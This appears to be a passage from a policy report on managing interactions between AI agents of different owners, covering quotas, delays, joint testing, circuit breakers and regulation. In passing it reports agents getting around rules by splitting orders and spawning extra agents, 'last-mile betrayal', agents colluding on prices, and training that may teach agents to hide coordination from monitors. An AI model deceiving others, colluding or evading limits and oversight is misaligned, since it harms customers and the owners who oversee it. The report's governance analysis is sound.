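A regulator is usually too slow to manage individual requests. It is more useful for requiring operators and deployers to adopt measures that none of them would adopt alone.

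### Quotas and admission control

A quota limits how much each owner can take, and admission control turns requests away once the system is full. Both prevent overload even if the agents' objectives conflict. In the earlier example of a shared link with a capacity of 12, eleven self-interested agents earned a total of 11 out of a possible 36. If the operator limits each agent to 6/11 of a unit, total use can't exceed 6. Each agent wants more than its quota however much the others use, so they all use their full quotas and earn 36 in total. The swings also disappear, because an agent held at its limit doesn't react to small changes in what the others do.

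The same limit would be fragile if it were voluntary. If ten agents kept to 6/11 of a unit and the eleventh used its best response of 3.27 units, the eleventh's earnings would rise from 3.27 to 10.7 and each of the others would lose 45% of theirs. Reid and colleagues expect competition to generally favor agents that take more over those that show restraint, and conclude that the shared framework has to enforce the limits. They cite classical research that found communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions.

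The operator of a reserve that refills has to adjust the quota to the reserve's level, cutting it as the reserve falls. The energy reserve in the earlier household experiment gained the most, 9.17 kWh a day, when it held 30 kWh. If the operator lets the households draw exactly that amount every night and a bad week lowers the reserve to 25 kWh, the reserve then gains only 8.9 kWh a day, and the unchanged quota drains it further each night.

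Owners can also get around a per-agent quota by running more agents, much as the inventory agent got around a per-order limit. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 agents each. An operator with paying customers can instead apply the quota to each account. This is much harder on the open internet because, according to Reid and colleagues, technical standards for agent identity exist but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

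### Slower and staggered reactions

Agents can also cause trouble by switching suppliers all at once. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as energy retail, in which software agents choose sellers on customers' behalf. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a large share of customers switch to it. The seller then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller.

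Suppose each of two sellers charges 10 plus 1 for every 100 customers it has. Seller A has 600 customers and charges 16, while seller B has 400 and charges 14. If all of A's customers switch to B, B has 1,000 customers and charges 20, while A charges 10. All 1,000 customers then move to A, and the cycle continues.

Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. This gives sellers and regulators time to respond, but if they do nothing, the swings are just as large, because the 600 customers still arrive together. A delay can also make a stable system unstable. Suppose four agents on the shared link each decide how much to change their use, and every change takes effect one round late. Without the delay, each agent can safely move up to 0.8 of the way to its best response in a round. With the delay, the limit is 0.4, because the agents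 order new corrections before the earlier ones have taken effect. A delay is safer if an agent can't submit a new change while another is pending.

Staggering the decisions addresses the problem more directly. If a random 5% of customers may switch each day, 30 of seller A's 600 customers leave on the first day. After three days, the two prices are within 0.3 of each other and stay that close. However, customers wait an average of 20 days for a chance to switch.

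Taking turns also settled the agents on the shared link, but it did not settle one pair of strongly coupled controllers. Taking turns is unsuitable for emergencies such as the Iberian blackout, when plants have to respond within seconds. Varying clients' risk rules reduced the worst falls in Kohli's simulated market.

### Published plans and prices

Publishing plans helps when agents conflict only because they don't know each other's plans. In another hypothetical example from their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old game consoles. A second agent orders enough stock to meet the demand expected at current prices, while a third raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. If the pricing agent had published its plan first, the ordering agent could have ordered less.

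The inventory and cash-flow agents could already observe and respond to each other's moves, so publishing plans would probably have sped up their dispute. In the control simulations, exchanging plans helped in the reactor plant but left the four-area power grid unstable.

Prices can help even when objectives conflict, because they make each owner pay for some of the burden its agents place on others. Reid and colleagues list pricing, quotas and rationing as ways for a platform to control consumption. But unlike a quota, a price doesn't cap total use directly, and adjusting it too strongly can cause swings, as in the boiler example. Prices also favour the owners who can pay most, which may be unacceptable for electricity or emergency communications.

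### Joint tests before deployment

Agents that pass every test when tested individually can still fail when they interact, as cars with adaptive cruise control did when they drove in a line. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents together in stages, starting with simple simulations, then moving to an isolated but realistic environment, a limited pilot, and finally full deployment with monitoring.

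One proposal for the inventory and cash-flow agents is to simulate several months of purchases and record the company's profit as well as each agent's own score. Another language model would classify each change to an order as cooperative, adversarial or an attempt to get around a rule. If split orders and "critical" labels became more common while both agents' scores held steady, the test would have exposed the conflict.

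Owners who want to test their agents with other companies' agents can't simply copy them into their own simulation, so Reid and colleagues propose agreements that require joint tests in a shared environment. Without such an agreement, an owner can build plausible substitutes, for instance from copies of its own agent, but the other companies' agents may behave differently. Hammond and colleagues point out that many mathematical results on stability make the unrealistic assumption that all agents learn in much the same way, and they recommend testing against a diverse set of agents.

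Rare failures are hard to find by simulation. A failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in deployment. But if the simulation produced no failures, the estimate is zero however large the factor. A tester could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1% at the 95% confidence level, so a safety factor of five would give an estimate of about 5%.

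Test results also go out of date when the agent or its environment changes. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording an agent's instructions or adding one tool in effect creates a different agent. In one example from the 2026 framework, a booking agent passes its tests with a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later, enough that even weakly correlated choices could cause overload.

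### Emergency stops

Circuit breakers limit the damage when other measures fail. Reid and colleagues describe automatic responses that become stricter as total use rises, from limits on each agent's requests to a pause of the whole system. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents can't exploit them. However, secrecy makes it harder for well-behaved owners to avoid reaching those levels.

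During the 2010 flash crash, the pause in E-mini trading helped stabilize that market but did not stop many individual shares from falling. AI agents could spread a failure across platforms in a similar way. Reid and colleagues write that no single operator could halt such a cascade, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' transactions.

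A badly designed stop mechanism can make a failure worse, as automatic disconnections did in the Iberian blackout and the AWS outage. When demand is the problem, turning requests away is usually safer than shutting down equipment.

### Disagreement and defection

Owners may never agree on how much weight a common objective should give each of them. Joint tests and staggered decisions may be easier for rivals to accept because they don't require owners to compare the value of their goals. Quotas, however, require dividing up capacity. Equal shares favour small users, while shares based on past use favour the heaviest users and give agents a reason to use more before the quota starts. An operator can impose a division without unanimous consent, but owners who can switch may move to another system.

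Even if owners agree, their agents may not carry out the agreement as intended. Reid and colleagues point out that a language-model agent interprets its instructions as it works. It may give a goal such as conserving a shared resource more or less weight than its owner intended, so the owner can break the agreement without meaning to.

Agents may also mislead one another about their needs or about work they claim to have finished. Reid and colleagues cite research on "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over repeated dealings and breaks its word when the stakes are highest. A record of past conduct deters small breaches better than a betrayal like this, and it does little if an agent can return under a new name. For valuable commitments, Reid and colleagues suggest contracts enforced by software, human approval, and a period in which owners can cancel. These offer more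 protection, but the last two slow transactions.

### Coordination that becomes collusion

Coordination that helps a network can harm customers in a market. Two self-interested agents on the shared link use 8 units in total. Cutting their use to 6 would relieve congestion and increase their combined earnings. If the agents are instead two firms selling a product, agreeing to the same cut in output makes them a cartel and raises the price their customers pay from 4 to 6.

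Agents can arrive at high prices without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but language-model agents have also converged on high prices in simulations.

This is a strong reason not to let rivals publish their future prices to one another. An operator that needs to know future demand could collect each owner's plan privately and publish only the total. With only two or three owners, though, each could still infer much about the others' plans from the total. Staggered decisions and fixed quotas require less information, so they carry less of this risk.

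Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces look for synchronized price changes and suspend the agents involved. Similar prices don't prove collusion, since rivals may be responding to the same costs. Agents' written reasoning may provide better evidence, but training agents to avoid suspicious reasoning may teach them to coordinate in ways that are harder to detect. Owners profit from collusion and have little reason to look for it, so monitoring has to be compulsory.

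### When the coordinator fails

When a central coordinator fails, it can bring down everything that depends on it. The speed planner in Nashville and the DNS automation at AWS both failed in use. Standardizing on one approved agent model carries a similar risk. Reid and colleagues warn that if a whole government or multinational company does this, a single flaw can affect the entire network.

A coordinator may also depend on the system it coordinates. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while those services increasingly need AI. A power-grid coordinator running in an ordinary data centre could lose its power or its connections during a blackout, when operators would need it most.

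Agents therefore need a safe way to continue without the coordinator. For example, each quota could expire after a few minutes and drop to a lower amount that the system could supply to every agent at once. A shared rule can sometimes replace the coordinator, as congestion control does for internet senders, but it works only if enough agents follow it.

### Agents that negotiate or learn restraint

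Outside coordination might be unnecessary if capable agents could negotiate fair arrangements or learn to restrain themselves. Some evidence suggests they can. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language-model agents developed shared conventions without a leader, and others in which agents took on distinct, stable roles once researchers prompted them to consider what other agents might do. The two copies that divided eight balls between them also needed only better instructions.

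How much restraint agents learn depends on the model. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents repeatedly chose between cooperating and acting selfishly, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the models had similar capabilities, which suggests that greater capability alone does not produce restraint.

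Owners' choices could also work against restraint. Hammond and colleagues argue that selecting agents for how well they do relative to others may favour selfish or deceptive ones. Owners select this way when they replace an agent because a rival's agent obtains more of a shared resource. Developers could counter this by training agents in settings that reward cooperation, but owners might still prefer agents that take more.

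Negotiated agreements could mainly benefit whoever owns the strongest agent. In research that Reid and colleagues review, more capable agents got significantly better deals from less capable ones. Agents are also easy to mislead. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In group debates, adding one persuasive adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

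Learning can also destabilize a shared system. Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents and its environment as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. When the agents' strategies are fixed, these quantities are their actions and the state of the environment. Agents that learn also change their strategies, at a speed that depends on settings such as the learning rate. The system may then cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling, even if it has an equilibrium that would suit everyone.

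Agents may also lack time to negotiate. They might have hours to agree on the next day's use of a battery, but the flash crash unfolded in minutes and the final stage of the Iberian blackout in seconds. Systems that can fail this quickly need limits in place before trouble starts.

### What is required today

Few binding rules deal with interactions between different owners' agents. In their survey of the field, Casper and Mindermann describe several provisions of the EU's AI Act that come close to doing so. The EU adopted the act in 2024 and is phasing in its requirements. Under the act, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or similar control, and providers must monitor such systems after release. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its provider must also limit the risk that its outputs distort its later operation through feedback loops.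 These duties apply to individual systems, and stopping one agent may do little to stop a loop that involves hundreds.

A framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. The official documents that Casper and Mindermann list specifically on interactions between agents are guidance, consultations or research. They include Singapore's model framework for AI agents, a US request for information, and a Chinese research report that names deadlock and resource overload among the risks.

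The US documents on critical infrastructure are also guidance. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* describes a 2024 framework from the Department of Homeland Security that covers 16 sectors. The framework divides the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation, and has no separate category for interactions between agents. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six allied countries issued joint guidance on integrating AI securely.

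Some older rules apply whether or not an owner uses AI. An AI agent that trades on an exchange is subject to the exchange's trading halts, and one that controls a power plant must follow the grid's voltage rules. Many online services limit by contract how many requests each customer can make. Quotas and emergency stops are already in use on particular systems. Compulsory joint tests between owners, mandatory delays for AI agents' transactions in general, and emergency stops that work across platforms are still proposals.

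Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting before AI is built so deeply into infrastructure that changes become difficult and expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a change that has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. The case for early action is strongest for measures that would be useful under almost any later rules, such as linking each agent to an accountable owner and keeping records that several companies can combine after a failure. It is weaker for detailed limits on speed or use, because the right limits depend on how agents behave together, and few companies have connected their agents yet.
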